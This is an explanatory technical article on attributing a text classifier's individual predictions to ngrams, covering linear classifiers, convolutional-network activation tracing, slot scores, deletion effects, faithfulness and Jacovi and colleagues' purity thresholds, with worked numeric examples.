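# Explaining a Text Classifier's Individual Decisions by Ngrams and Activations

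## What does an explanation of a single classification contain?

Text classification assigns a document one label from a fixed set. For example, spam filters classify email, and sentiment classifiers sort product and film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers are built with supervised machine learning. People label a collection of documents by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier then gives each new document a label, usually with a probability, but without an explanation.

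A prediction-level explanation describes why the trained model gave one particular document its label. For text, the explanation is usually a list. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) defines it as an ordered list of the words or ngrams in the input that are most relevant to the prediction. An ngram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "did n't work" is a 3-gram (many programs split "didn't" into two words). Words or ngrams that support the predicted class are called evidence, and those that count against it are called counter-evidence.

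### The case where the list is exact

With one old and simple family of classifiers nobody has to estimate this list, because the arithmetic of the prediction already contains it. A linear classifier over ngrams counts how often each ngram in its vocabulary occurs in the document, multiplies each count by a weight fixed in training, and adds up the products together with one constant, the bias:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

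Here $x_i$ is the count of ngram $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is the bias. $z$ is the logit, the classifier's score for a class before conversion to a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as the weighted sum of the evidence for the class. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the logit to a probability. A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the classifier assigns the label "positive" to any text with a logit above zero.

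This example uses an invented review, "great cast , great music , but a slow plot . not bad on dvd .", and a classifier with invented weights. Seven of the review's ngrams have nonzero weights, and the bias is −0.3.

| Ngram | Weight | Count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | +1.2 | 2 | +2.4 |
| not bad | +2.1 | 1 | +2.1 |
| dvd | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| bad | −1.6 | 1 | −1.6 |
| slow | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
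| slow plot | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| not | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The contributions sum to 1.9, the bias lowers the logit to 1.6, and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.83 that the review is positive. The evidence is therefore "great", "not bad" and "dvd", and the counter-evidence is "bad", "slow", "slow plot" and "not". If the logit were below zero, the label would be "negative" and the two lists would swap. The numbers in the last column are attribution scores, which measure how much each ngram counted for or against the predicted class. These scores are exact, so setting the count of "great" to zero lowers the logit by 2.4, to −0.8, which flips the label.

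The scores are exact for ngram counts, which is slightly different from being exact for words. Deleting the word "bad" from the review removes two rows of the table, −1.6 for "bad" alone and +2.1 for a longer ngram that contains it, so the logit falls by 0.5 even though "bad" alone is counter-evidence.

A large contribution can also be uninformative. Jurafsky and Martin work through a review with six hand-made features, one of which is the logarithm of the review's length. Length contributes 2.9 to the logit of 0.833, so the label would flip without it. But a review half as long would still get about 2.4 from the same feature. Nearly every review gets a similar contribution, so it would be odd to say that the model called this one positive because of its length. Molnar's *Explain Individual Predictions* uses a linear model of bicycle data to make the general point that a feature's effect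 on one prediction only makes sense in comparison with the distribution of that feature's effects over the data.

With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and its own logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. The relative probability of two classes therefore depends on the difference between their logits. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-class example, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. It is strong evidence for positive over neutral but almost none for positive over negative, which a list giving only the 3.5 would not show.

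### What a neural network takes away

A neural network has layers of internal units between the words and the logits. For a given text, each unit computes a number, its activation, from its inputs. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

Even one internal unit can make a word's contribution depend on the other words in the text. Suppose "good" adds 1.5 to the logit, "not" subtracts 0.2, and a single unit, with a weight of −3 on the logit, has an activation of 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. The text "not good" then has a logit of 1.5 − 0.2 − 3 = −1.7, so the label is negative. Adding "good" to an empty text raises the logit by 1.5, but adding it to a text that already contains "not" lowers the logit by 1.5. Deleting each word in turn gives scores of −1.5 for "good" and −3.2 for "not", which sum to −4.7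 rather than the logit of −1.7. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. In a linear classifier, each word would have the same effect however it was measured.

The linear classifier gave "not bad" its own row in the table because someone had decided beforehand to count word pairs as features. A neural network forms its combinations during training, and nobody has a list of them.

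In the "not good" example, the logit is still a plain sum if the unit's activation is included as its own term. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) relied on this property in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. When the last layer is linear, one can measure exactly how much each activation contributes to the logit of each class, though they note that the problem becomes significantly harder with non-linear final layers. The explanation must then identify which words produced each activation. This is comparatively easy in a convolutional network. Each filter is a learned weight pattern that scores every ngram of a fixed length, and it passes on only its highest score, which belongs to one ngram.

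In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each word's influence depends on every other word present, because the attention mechanism combines information from all the words using mixing weights that must sum to one. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that, trivial cases aside, simple transformers cannot represent a model that assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a weight and adds the weights up. It concludes that the usual attribution scores are insufficient to model a transformer. That seems right for the whole function, but the proof does not show how badly a list of scores misrepresents a single prediction.

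Transformers are also what most developers would now use, and the convolutional network is mainly the historical starting point. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compares the present options on 46 English test sets from recent research papers, including encoders such as RoBERTa (mid-sized transformers that developers fine-tune, that is, train further on labelled examples), fine-tuned large language models, large language models that are only prompted, and the new Typed Decision Models, which return a probability for every answer option without any training on the task. Jev, a Typed Decision Model, matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets with a prompt alone. Where a prompt fell short, fine-tuning a large language model on 500 labelled examples was the most accurate option. Cost, however, favours encoders. *Cost-Aware Model Selection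 for Text Classification* (2026) reports a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over classes) on film reviews of 94.8 for the best encoder and 96.5 for the best prompted model, and on another task encoders did at least as well at roughly a hundredth of the cost. Linear ngram classifiers are also still used, mostly as baselines. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) includes several built on sequences of one to three words. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), such classifiers scored 89.9% against 84.2% for a fine-tuned encoder, though each was trained on data from its own task, while the encoder had to handle all the tasks.

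### One prediction or the whole model, from inside or outside

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish prediction interpretability, which concerns how a model arrived at one output, from model interpretability, which concerns what the model has learned in general. Other researchers call these local and global explanation. For the linear classifier, the full table of weights explains the model, while the contributions for one review explain one prediction. The word "awful" may have the most negative weight in the vocabulary, but it does not affect the label of a review that does not contain it. The word "dvd" has a modest weight that might rank far down the table, yet it is the third-largest piece of evidence in the review above.

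Methods also differ in the access they need to the model. White-box methods read the network's weights, its activations, or the gradients that measure how the output would respond to small changes. Black-box methods only query the model, submitting altered copies of the text, for instance with a word missing, and recording how the output changes.

A method that reads a classifier's internals depends on the classifier's design. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine explanation methods on a convolutional network, but they could not include the one that Jacovi and colleagues had proposed for this kind of network, because it required a single linear layer at the end and theirs had an extra hidden layer. A method that only queries the classifier would have worked with or without the extra layer. It would also work on a commercial service whose weights are secret, but it could use only the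 output that the service returns. Jev, for example, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, as Šuppa and Kopčan report, so the effect of deleting a minor word may not show up.

Different methods can produce explanations of the same form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes the most common form as one real number per input token. A simpler form, the rationale, marks a set of words as important without scoring them. Keeping only the few highest-scoring words turns the scores into a rationale.

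### Faithful and plausible lists

These very different procedures produce lists that look alike, so a list's appearance is a poor guide to its quality. Researchers instead consider an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for both terms.

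Suppose someone explains the classification of the review above with the list "great", "not bad", "music". This list is plausible but unfaithful. Each item is a sensible sign that someone liked a film, but "music" has a weight of zero in this classifier, and the list omits "dvd", which added 0.8 to the logit, perhaps because people who bought the disc and mentioned it were already fans. The faithful list, which includes "dvd", looks worse but is far more useful to a developer, who may want to remove that quirk from the training data. With a linear classifier, anyone can catch the unfaithful list by looking up the weights of "music" and "dvd", but a neural network has no table of ngram weights to check.

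Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, in which a system explains the model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because nice-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. So a user study in which explanations improve people's decisions is evidence that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful. Sun therefore treats utility as a third quality, separate from the other two.

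They worry about a less artificial case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks like nonsense, which the judge would be more likely to doubt.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether a list is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the list. Nor should faithfulness be measured by comparing the list with words that human annotators marked as important, because those words show why a person, rather than the model, would choose the label. The rule matters most for wrong predictions, where a faithful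 list will often look strange because the model went wrong. They also thought it unproductive to keep proving that particular methods are not perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs. They called for degrees of faithfulness instead.

Six years later, researchers still have no agreed scale for those degrees. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of three existing measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices the general requirement leaves open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original, and argue that these choices must be made according to the explanation's purpose. The purpose can be legal. For example, lenders in the United States who refuse a loan must state the principal reasons,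 and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision.

Shanklin and colleagues' definition also differs a little from Jacovi and Goldberg's older one. It refers to the model's behaviour on a particular input rather than to the model's reasoning process. The difference may be slight for a list of ngrams, but it is larger for a list of activations, because two networks can give the same output for every text and compute it through different internal units. A list of units could then be true of one network and false of the other, and comparing their outputs would not reveal this.

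## How is a convolutional network's decision traced back to ngrams?

A convolutional network with a single layer of filters is simple enough to write out in full, and its logit is a sum of terms that each belong to one ngram. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) trained networks of this kind with little tuning and improved on the best published results in four of seven tasks. The formulas below come from Jacovi and colleagues, who analysed a slightly simpler version.

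### From words to logits

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Jacovi and colleagues used 50 numbers per word and Kim used 300. Both started from ready-made vectors, which other researchers had trained on large collections of text so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. For an ngram of $\ell$ words starting at position $i$, the network joins the word vectors end to end:

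$$\mathbf{u}_i = [\mathbf{w}_i; \dots; \mathbf{w}_{i+\ell-1}]$$

A filter $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a list of the same length, $d\ell$ numbers, which stay fixed after training. The filter's score for the ngram is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

$$F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle$$

Suppose each word has only two numbers, (1, −2) for "not" and (0, 3) for "bad". The 2-gram "not bad" becomes (1, −2, 0, 3). A filter with the numbers (0.5, −1, 1, 0.5) gives it a score of 0.5 + 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 4. The filter scores every other 2-gram in the text the same way.

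Max-pooling then keeps only the highest of a filter's scores, and ReLU replaces that score with zero if it is negative. The result is the filter's activation:

$$p_j = \text{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right)$$

Kim's network differs in two details that don't change the trace much. It adds a constant, the filter's bias, to each score, and it applies the non-linear function before taking the maximum. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the activation is the same whichever step comes first. The bias shifts all of a filter's scores by the same amount, so it affects the size of the activation but not which ngram scores highest.

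Kim took max-pooling from *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), which used it in a network that labels the role each word plays in relation to a verb. The argument there was that an average makes little sense when most words in a sentence have no influence on the answer. Pooling also produces one number per filter however long the text is, which the last layer needs because it has a fixed number of weights. That layer computes the logit of each class $k$ as a weighted sum of the activations:

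$$z_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, p_j$$

Developers cover ngrams of several lengths by running a set of filters for each length in parallel and including all the activations in the same sum. Jacovi and colleagues used filters for two, three and four words.

### Following each activation back

Each activation comes from one ngram, the one with the filter's highest score. If $i^*(j)$ is the position of that winning ngram for filter $j$, the logit becomes

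$$z_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\,\text{ReLU}\left(\langle \mathbf{u}_{i^*(j)}, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle\right)$$

Tracing the decision means recording these positions while the network runs and then computing each term. If an ngram wins for several filters, its contribution to the logit is the sum of their terms, and if it wins for none, it contributes nothing. The contributions of all the winning ngrams, plus the last layer's bias if it has one, add up exactly to the logit, as they did in the linear classifier.

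This selection rules out fewer ngrams when the network has more filters. Kim's networks had 300, with 100 each for three, four and five words, and the film-review sentences in one of his datasets averaged 20 words. A 20-word sentence contains only 51 ngrams of those lengths, so the average ngram wins for about six filters. A list of winners may therefore leave out very little, and the ngrams have to be sorted by the size of their contributions.

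Kim inspected the word vectors rather than tracing ngrams, and found that "bad" was among the nearest neighbours of "good" before training on sentiment but not after. This matters for the trace because every filter gives similar scores to words with similar vectors. While "good" and "bad" are close together, a filter scores "a good film" and "a bad film" almost the same.

Other researchers had already traced pooled values back to the text, but only to count how many came from each position in a sentence. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* plots these counts for a network with 300 pooled values, and most of the values come from around the verb and the word that the network is labelling. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Analysis of Short Texts*, dos Santos and Gatti (2014) plotted the same counts for a sentiment network. In "It 's just incredibly dull",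 the words "incredibly dull" supplied 69% of the 300 values, and in "It 's definitely not dull", "definitely not dull" supplied 77%. Dos Santos and Gatti took charts like these as a sign that the network handles negation robustly.

That seems too generous, because an even spread over five words would already give any three of them 60%. Each count also belongs to the middle word of a five-word window, so a value that the chart credits to "incredibly" also depends on "just". The counts don't show which class each value supports. Multiplying the values by output weights would not show this either, because dos Santos and Gatti's network had another non-linear layer after the pooling.

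A year later, dos Santos, Xiang and Zhou (2015), in *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a network without that extra layer and computed the contributions exactly. Their task was to name the relation between two marked nouns in a sentence, for example that an introduction is part of a book. For each 3-gram, they added up the terms of the relation's score that traced back to it. They then collected the largest contributors from all correctly classified test sentences. "Away from the" ranked highest for sentences in which the second noun is the origin of the first, and "the source of" ranked highest for those in which the first is the origin of the second. These lists describe the model as a whole, but each entry came from explaining a single prediction.

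The trace ends at the word vectors, so it leads back to words only if each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. In dos Santos and colleagues' network, each word's vector also encoded its distance from the two nouns, so the same 3-gram could get different scores in different places.

The gap is wider in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024), which puts convolutional filters on top of BERT, a transformer whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding text. The paper looks for phrases that lead to the censorship of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It lists each filter's output weight next to the filter's highest-scoring phrases. A filter with a weight of 1.42 scores highest on phrases about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which fits "Wuhan virus", a phrase known to attract censors. But Ayers and colleagues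 warn that a phrase's vectors contain information beyond its own words. A trace through such a network still gives the right position in the text, but words elsewhere may account for part of the score.

The trace depends on max-pooling too. If a network mixes all the ngrams with attention weights instead, no filter has a single winner.

### Which class a filter supports

As in a linear classifier, a contribution to one logit can mislead, because what counts is the difference between logits. With two classes, this is

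$$z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}} = \sum_j (W_{\text{pos},j} - W_{\text{neg},j})\, p_j$$

Suppose a filter has an activation of 4 and output weights of 0.9 for positive and 0.8 for negative. It adds 3.6 to the positive logit and 3.2 to the negative logit, so it is weak evidence for positive, raising the difference (positive minus negative) by only 0.4. Another filter, with weights of −0.1 and −0.6, lowers both logits, but at the same activation it raises the difference by 2, five times as much as the first filter.

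Jacovi and colleagues give each filter a class, the one for which it has the largest output weight:

$$c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$$

With two classes, a filter's class label always gives the right direction of its effect. Both filters in the example are labeled positive, although one has five times the effect of the other, so the label is a poor substitute for the weights.

Direction is harder to define when there are more than two classes. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) defines an ngram's relevance to a class as its contribution to that class minus the mean of its contributions to the others. For two classes, this is the difference between the two contributions. For three, it can hide a near-tie. The exclamation mark in Jurafsky and Martin's three-class example would have a relevance to positive of 4.6 because its weight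 for neutral is so low, even though it barely separates positive from negative. To explain why the model chose one class over another, the difference between the ngram's contributions to those two classes is more useful. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg note in the documentation of their code that they have not tested it extensively on more than two classes.

### Splitting an ngram's score among its words

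An inner product is a sum, so it can be cut into parts. If $\mathbf{f}_j^{(s)}$ is the block of $d$ numbers in filter $j$ that lines up with the $s$-th word of the ngram, then

$$\langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle = \sum_{s=1}^{\ell} \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+s-1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(s)} \rangle$$

Each term is a slot score, the part of the filter's score that comes from the word in one position. In the toy example, the first two products come from "not" and the last two from "bad", so the score of 4 splits into 2.5 for "not" and 1.5 for "bad".

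A word's slot score does not depend on the other words in the ngram, so before pooling and ReLU, a filter is a small linear classifier over words in fixed positions. Pooling and ReLU then let the network respond to combinations of words. A 2-gram filter can serve as the unit in the earlier "not good" example if it has a bias of −1 and gives a slot score of 1 to "not" in the first position, 1 to "good" in the second, and 0 to everything else. "Not good" scores 1, while "not long" and "very good" score 0.

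Jacovi and colleagues show slot scores for two product reviews, using a small ten-filter model that they trained for the purpose. The model classified the first review, which contains "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection", as positive. It classified the second, which describes a product that "sucked" and lights that "did n't work", as negative. The table gives each filter's winning ngram in both reviews, with the slot scores and their sum. "(pad)" marks filler that the network adds at the ends of a text, and "(rare)" marks a word outside its vocabulary.

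| Filter | Class | Winner in the positive review | Winner in the negative review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pos | (pad) (pad) my: 0.70 + 1.65 + 0.16 = 2.51 | product sucked was: 0.12 + 2.05 + 0.10 = 2.27 |
| 1 | pos | . very well: 0.98 + 2.17 + 2.63 = 5.78 | overall a bad: 2.53 + 1.40 − 1.16 = 2.77 |
| 2 | neg | (pad) my (rare): 1.31 − 0.07 + 0.21 = 1.45 | lights did n't: −0.33 + 1.12 + 1.63 = 2.42 |
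| 3 | neg | (rare) fits perfectly: 0.28 + 0.61 + 0.03 = 0.92 | (pad) this product: −0.20 + 1.43 + 0.51 = 1.74 |
| 4 | neg | looking and offers: 0.60 + 0.12 + 0.50 = 1.22 | did n't work: 1.21 + 0.97 + 2.65 = 4.83 |
| 5 | neg | good protection (pad): 0.52 + 1.60 − 0.01 = 2.11 | sucked was not: 0.98 + 0.59 + 1.32 = 2.89 |
| 6 | pos | (rare) fits perfectly: −0.06 + 2.36 + 1.82 = 4.12 | work overall a: −0.25 + 4.05 − 0.21 = 3.59 |
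| 7 | neg | fits perfectly .: 1.34 − 0.71 + 1.47 = 2.10 | was not loud: −0.33 + 2.85 + 0.52 = 3.04 |
| 8 | neg | . very well: −0.01 + 1.97 − 0.55 = 1.41 | a bad product: −0.45 + 3.08 + 1.32 = 3.95 |
| 9 | pos | perfectly . very: 4.13 + 0.45 − 0.01 = 4.57 | (pad) (pad) this: 0.38 + 0.15 + 1.66 = 2.19 |

The slot scores make some odd-looking ngrams easier to read. In "perfectly . very", which runs across the end of a sentence, "perfectly" supplies 4.13 of the 4.57 score, and the other two words are there only because the filter is three words wide. In "did n't work", all three words contribute to the score of 4.83, and the largest part, 2.65, comes from "work", which is hardly a negative word. Presumably "work" often came right after "n't" in the training reviews, so the filter could give it a high score in the third position with few errors.

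The same word can get very different scores from different filters and positions. "Perfectly" appears in four winning ngrams in the first review, with slot scores of 4.13, 1.82, 0.03 and −0.71. The same ngram can also win for filters that support opposite classes, as ". very well" does for filter 1 (positive) and filter 8 (negative). Every filter has a winning ngram, even when no ngram in the text matches it well, which is why "product sucked was" wins for a positive filter in the second review. Jacovi and colleagues use a threshold for each filter to remove such accidental winners.

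The tables in their paper give each filter's class but not its output weights, so readers can't use them to calculate the logit or even rank the ngrams by contribution. In the first review, ". very well" has the highest score, 5.78, compared with 4.57 for "perfectly . very". But if the difference between the two output weights were 0.2 for filter 1 and 0.6 for filter 9, the filters would contribute about 1.2 and 2.7, and "perfectly . very" would rank above ". very well".

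Scores from different filters have no common scale. Multiplying all of a filter's numbers by ten makes its scores ten times as high, but if its output weights are also divided by ten, the network's output stays the same for every text, because ReLU scales with its input. The scores of two ngrams can be compared under the same filter, but across filters only the products of scores and output weights are comparable.

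Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, carried the calculation through to the end. They divided each winning score among the words of its ngram, multiplied by the output weights, and added up the results for each word over all the ngrams containing it. This produces one number per word and class. (They wrote that Jacovi and colleagues had not connected words with ngram scores, which overlooks the slot scores. The missing part was the output weights.)

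Biases complicate this division because a bias belongs to no word. Cheng and colleagues divide it among the words in proportion to their slot scores, which can produce extreme values when those scores nearly cancel. For example, if the slot scores are 2.0 and −1.9 and the bias is 1, the ngram's score is 1.1, but the slot scores add up to only 0.1. The words' shares of the bias are then 20 and −19, which bring their totals to 22 and −20.9. Cheng and colleagues split the ngram's score equally when the sum of the slot scores is very close to zero, but sums just outside the cut-off still have this problem. Listing the bias as a separate item seems safer.

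They also found ReLU useful in the explanation. Without it, a filter whose scores are all negative still passes on its least negative score. The ngram with that score would then count against the class that the filter supports, merely because no ngram in the text matches the filter. With ReLU, the activation is zero and the ngram doesn't count against the class.

### What deleting an ngram would do

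For the ngram counts of the linear classifier, a contribution was the amount by which the logit would fall without that ngram, but this is not true for the convolutional network. Jacovi and colleagues do not report this difference as a finding, but it follows from the equations above.

Suppose a filter's winning ngram scores 4.6, the runner-up elsewhere in the review scores 4.4, and the filter's output weight is 0.5. The winner contributes 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3 to the logit. If the winner disappears and nothing else changes, the maximum drops to 4.4 rather than to zero, and the logit falls by only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In general, if $F_j^{(1)}$ and $F_j^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest scores of filter $j$, the fall is

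$$W_{kj}\left(\text{ReLU}(F_j^{(1)}) - \text{ReLU}(F_j^{(2)})\right)$$

When an ngram has the highest score for several filters, the falls caused by deleting it add up. The effect of deletion equals the ngram's full contribution only when the next-highest score is zero or less.

The contribution of 2.3 correctly measures how much the logit would fall if someone set the filter's activation to zero. That is a change to the network, though, and a reader of the list will probably be thinking about changes to the text. If a product review contains both "did n't work" and "stopped working", and one filter scores them 4.6 and 4.4, the filter's whole contribution goes to "did n't work" in the list, and "stopped working" is left out. Removing either phrase alone would have little effect, but removing both might change the label.

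Exact repetition is the extreme case, because the gap between the winning ngram and the runner-up is zero. The linear classifier counted both occurrences of "great", but under max-pooling a second copy of the winning ngram adds nothing, and deleting one copy changes nothing. Cheng and colleagues keep the value of every ngram whose score equals the maximum, so two identical ngrams would both get full credit, and the total would exceed the logit. Giving the phrase credit once, however many copies there are, avoids this.

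Deleting an ngram changes more than the formula accounts for, because ngrams overlap. The second review in the table contains "all lights did n't work overall a bad product". Deleting "did n't work" removes five 3-grams, including the winners for filters 2 and 6. It also puts "lights" next to "overall", which creates two new 3-grams, "all lights overall" and "lights overall a".

We can calculate part of the deletion's effect from the table. Filter 6, which supports positive, gave "work overall a" a score of 3.59. "Overall" contributes 4.05 in the second position, and the other two words lower the total slightly. In the new ngram "lights overall a", "overall" and "a" keep their positions and together score 3.84. If "lights" has a slot score above −0.25 in the first position, filter 6's activation goes up. The deletion would then move the logits towards positive partly through a phrase that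 was not in the review. Replacing the three words with padding would keep "lights" and "overall" apart, but padding also affects the scores. In the first review, one padding token adds 1.65 to the score of filter 0.

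## Which of the traced ngrams influenced the decision?

Every filter has a winning ngram in every text, so the raw trace mixes ngrams that matter with ngrams that won only because their competitors scored even lower. ReLU removes none of the twenty winners in the table of the two product reviews, because all their scores are positive. In the positive review, six of the ten winners belonged to negative filters. The trace therefore lists ngrams such as "looking and offers" and "good protection" as counter-evidence, although the review contains no complaints.

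Jacovi and colleagues call a winner deliberate if its filter gave it a high score, which probably means that the ngram is informative about the class. They call it accidental if its score was low and it won only because no other ngram scored higher. The last layer receives only the scores, not the words, so they reasoned that the size of the score must distinguish deliberate winners from accidental ones. Earlier tracing methods highlighted all the winners.

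### A threshold for each filter

To find how high a score has to be, the method runs the trained network on a collection of texts. For every filter $j$ and text $r$, it records the activation $p_j^{(r)}$ and whether the predicted class $c^{(r)}$ matches the filter's class $c_j$ (the class for which the filter has its largest output weight). It does not use the correct labels, which is appropriate because an explanation must also describe what the network does on texts it gets wrong.

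Ideally, one threshold would separate the two groups of texts. The prediction would match the filter's class whenever the activation was above the threshold and never when it was below. Real filters are messier, so Jacovi and colleagues use purity, the share of the activations at or above a threshold $t$ that come from texts where the two classes match:

$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\left|\{r : p_j^{(r)} \ge t \ \text{and}\ c^{(r)} = c_j\}\right|}{\left|\{r : p_j^{(r)} \ge t\}\right|}$$

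Each filter's threshold is the lowest value with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a filter has six recorded activations. The prediction matched the filter's class in the texts that produced activations of 0.9, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0, but not in those that produced 0.4 and 1.3.

| Threshold | Activations at or above it | Matches among them | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
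| 1.3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The threshold is 0.9. The activation of 1.3 also passes, although it came from a text with the other label, so passing the threshold only makes an ngram likely evidence. Purity doesn't rise steadily with the threshold, and it drops between 0.9 and 1.3 because a match is removed while a mismatch remains. If the required purity were 0.85, the threshold would be 1.8.

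Jacovi and colleagues chose a minimum purity of 0.75 by experiment and don't claim it suits every network. In a network with more filters, more of them contribute to each decision, so each one agrees with the outcome less often, and the same minimum purity discards more ngrams. They recommend choosing the minimum on training or validation data, and their code makes it a setting.

The formula also ignores how often the network predicts each class. All three of their datasets have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a filter unrelated to the label has a purity of about 0.5 at any threshold. But if a network labelled 80% of its texts positive, a useless positive filter would have a purity of about 0.8 with no threshold, and all its winners would pass. A negative filter would have to raise its purity from a baseline of about 0.2 to 0.75. With unbalanced data, it would make more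 sense to require some improvement over the base rate.

Text length probably matters as well. The highest of 400 scores is usually higher than the highest of 20, even when none of the ngrams is related to what the filter detects. A long review may therefore be more likely than a one-sentence review to contain an irrelevant ngram that passes the threshold.

### Removing the low scores

To test the thresholds, Jacovi and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with a function that sets every activation below the filter's threshold to zero:

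$$p_j = m_j \cdot [\,m_j \ge t_j\,]$$

Here $m_j$ is the filter's highest score in the text, and the bracket equals 1 if that score reaches the filter's threshold $t_j$ and 0 otherwise.

Setting the low activations to zero did not reduce the network's accuracy, which suggests that the network did not need them. On a dataset of about 10,000 film-review sentences, with the required purity at 0.75, the new function set about 44% of the activations to zero, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on product reviews were similar. One filter lost 99.99% of its activations, so the network did just as well with that filter practically switched off.

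The thresholds keep only three of the ten winners in the explanation of the negative product review. These are "sucked was not", "did n't work" and "a bad product", all from negative filters. The thresholds remove the winners of the four positive filters, along with "lights did n't", "was not loud" and "(pad) this product". "Was not loud" is removed with a score of 3.04 while "sucked was not" is kept with 2.89, because each filter has its own threshold. Jacovi and colleagues point out that many negative filters had to select an ngram from the positive review although it has no strongly negative phrase, and that the thresholds remove those selections.

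Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the thresholds also discard 44% of the winning ngrams, but the share may be smaller, because an ngram can win for several filters and leaves the list only if it fails all of their thresholds. If an ngram won for three filters and each activation had an independent 44% chance of failing, the ngram would disappear only about 9% of the time (0.44³). If a network has hundreds of filters and the texts are short, the cleaned list may be almost as long as the raw one.

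The rule can also accept a threshold based on almost no data, as it did for the filter that lost nearly everything. In a dataset of 10,000 sentences, 0.01% is a single activation, and a single activation from a matching text has a purity of 1. This did no harm here because the filter was useless anyway, but it would be sensible to require a minimum number of activations above the threshold.

### Dataset accuracy and single decisions

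*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the workshop where the method first appeared, summarises the finding by saying that low activations do not affect the prediction. That claim is stronger than the test can support. In the original network, an activation just below the threshold contributes to the logit in the same way as one just above it. The test shows that the network can do without these activations on average, but they may still decide some individual cases.

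The removed activations must have determined the original label of at least a few sentences, since accuracy can't rise unless some labels change. There could be many more such sentences, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out in the accuracy.

Suppose a positive filter has a threshold of 2.0 and an activation of 1.9 on some review, and its output weight for positive is 0.5 higher than its weight for negative. The filter then adds 0.95 to the difference between the positive and negative logits. If the total difference is 0.6, the classifier labels the review positive only because of this filter, but the cleaned list omits the filter's ngram because its activation is below the threshold.

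A developer can deal with this in two easy ways. One is to run the thresholded network on the text and trust the cleaned list only if the label stays the same. The other is to use the thresholded network as the actual classifier. Everything below the threshold then contributes exactly zero, so the cleaned list is complete. On the film reviews, this would not have reduced accuracy.

A display could also keep the original network and add one line for the combined contribution of the omitted ngrams. Without that line, the listed contributions don't add up to the logit.

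Jacovi and colleagues used agreement with the predicted class because, they say, one cannot directly measure which activations influence the decision. In their own network, however, this seems possible, because the last layer is linear and each activation's contribution to the logits can be calculated exactly. Agreement is also a poor substitute for contribution. A filter with almost no weight on the output can have high purity just because its ngrams tend to occur in texts that are positive for other reasons. Conversely, a negative filter that responds to mild complaints found mostly in favourable reviews will have low purity, and the thresholds may remove it, even though it lowers the positive logit relative to the negative one whenever it responds.

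But contributions alone can be misleading. Like the review-length feature in Jurafsky and Martin's example, a filter that has an activation of about 2 on nearly every text doesn't help much to explain why this one got its label. The thresholds help with this problem, but comparing the activation with the filter's average would address it more directly. Suppose the average is 2.1, the activation on this review is 2.3 and the difference between the output weights is 0.5. The filter then contributes 1.15 to the difference between the logits, but only 0.1 of that is specific to the review. The best list would probably use contributions for the order and typical activations to decide what to show.

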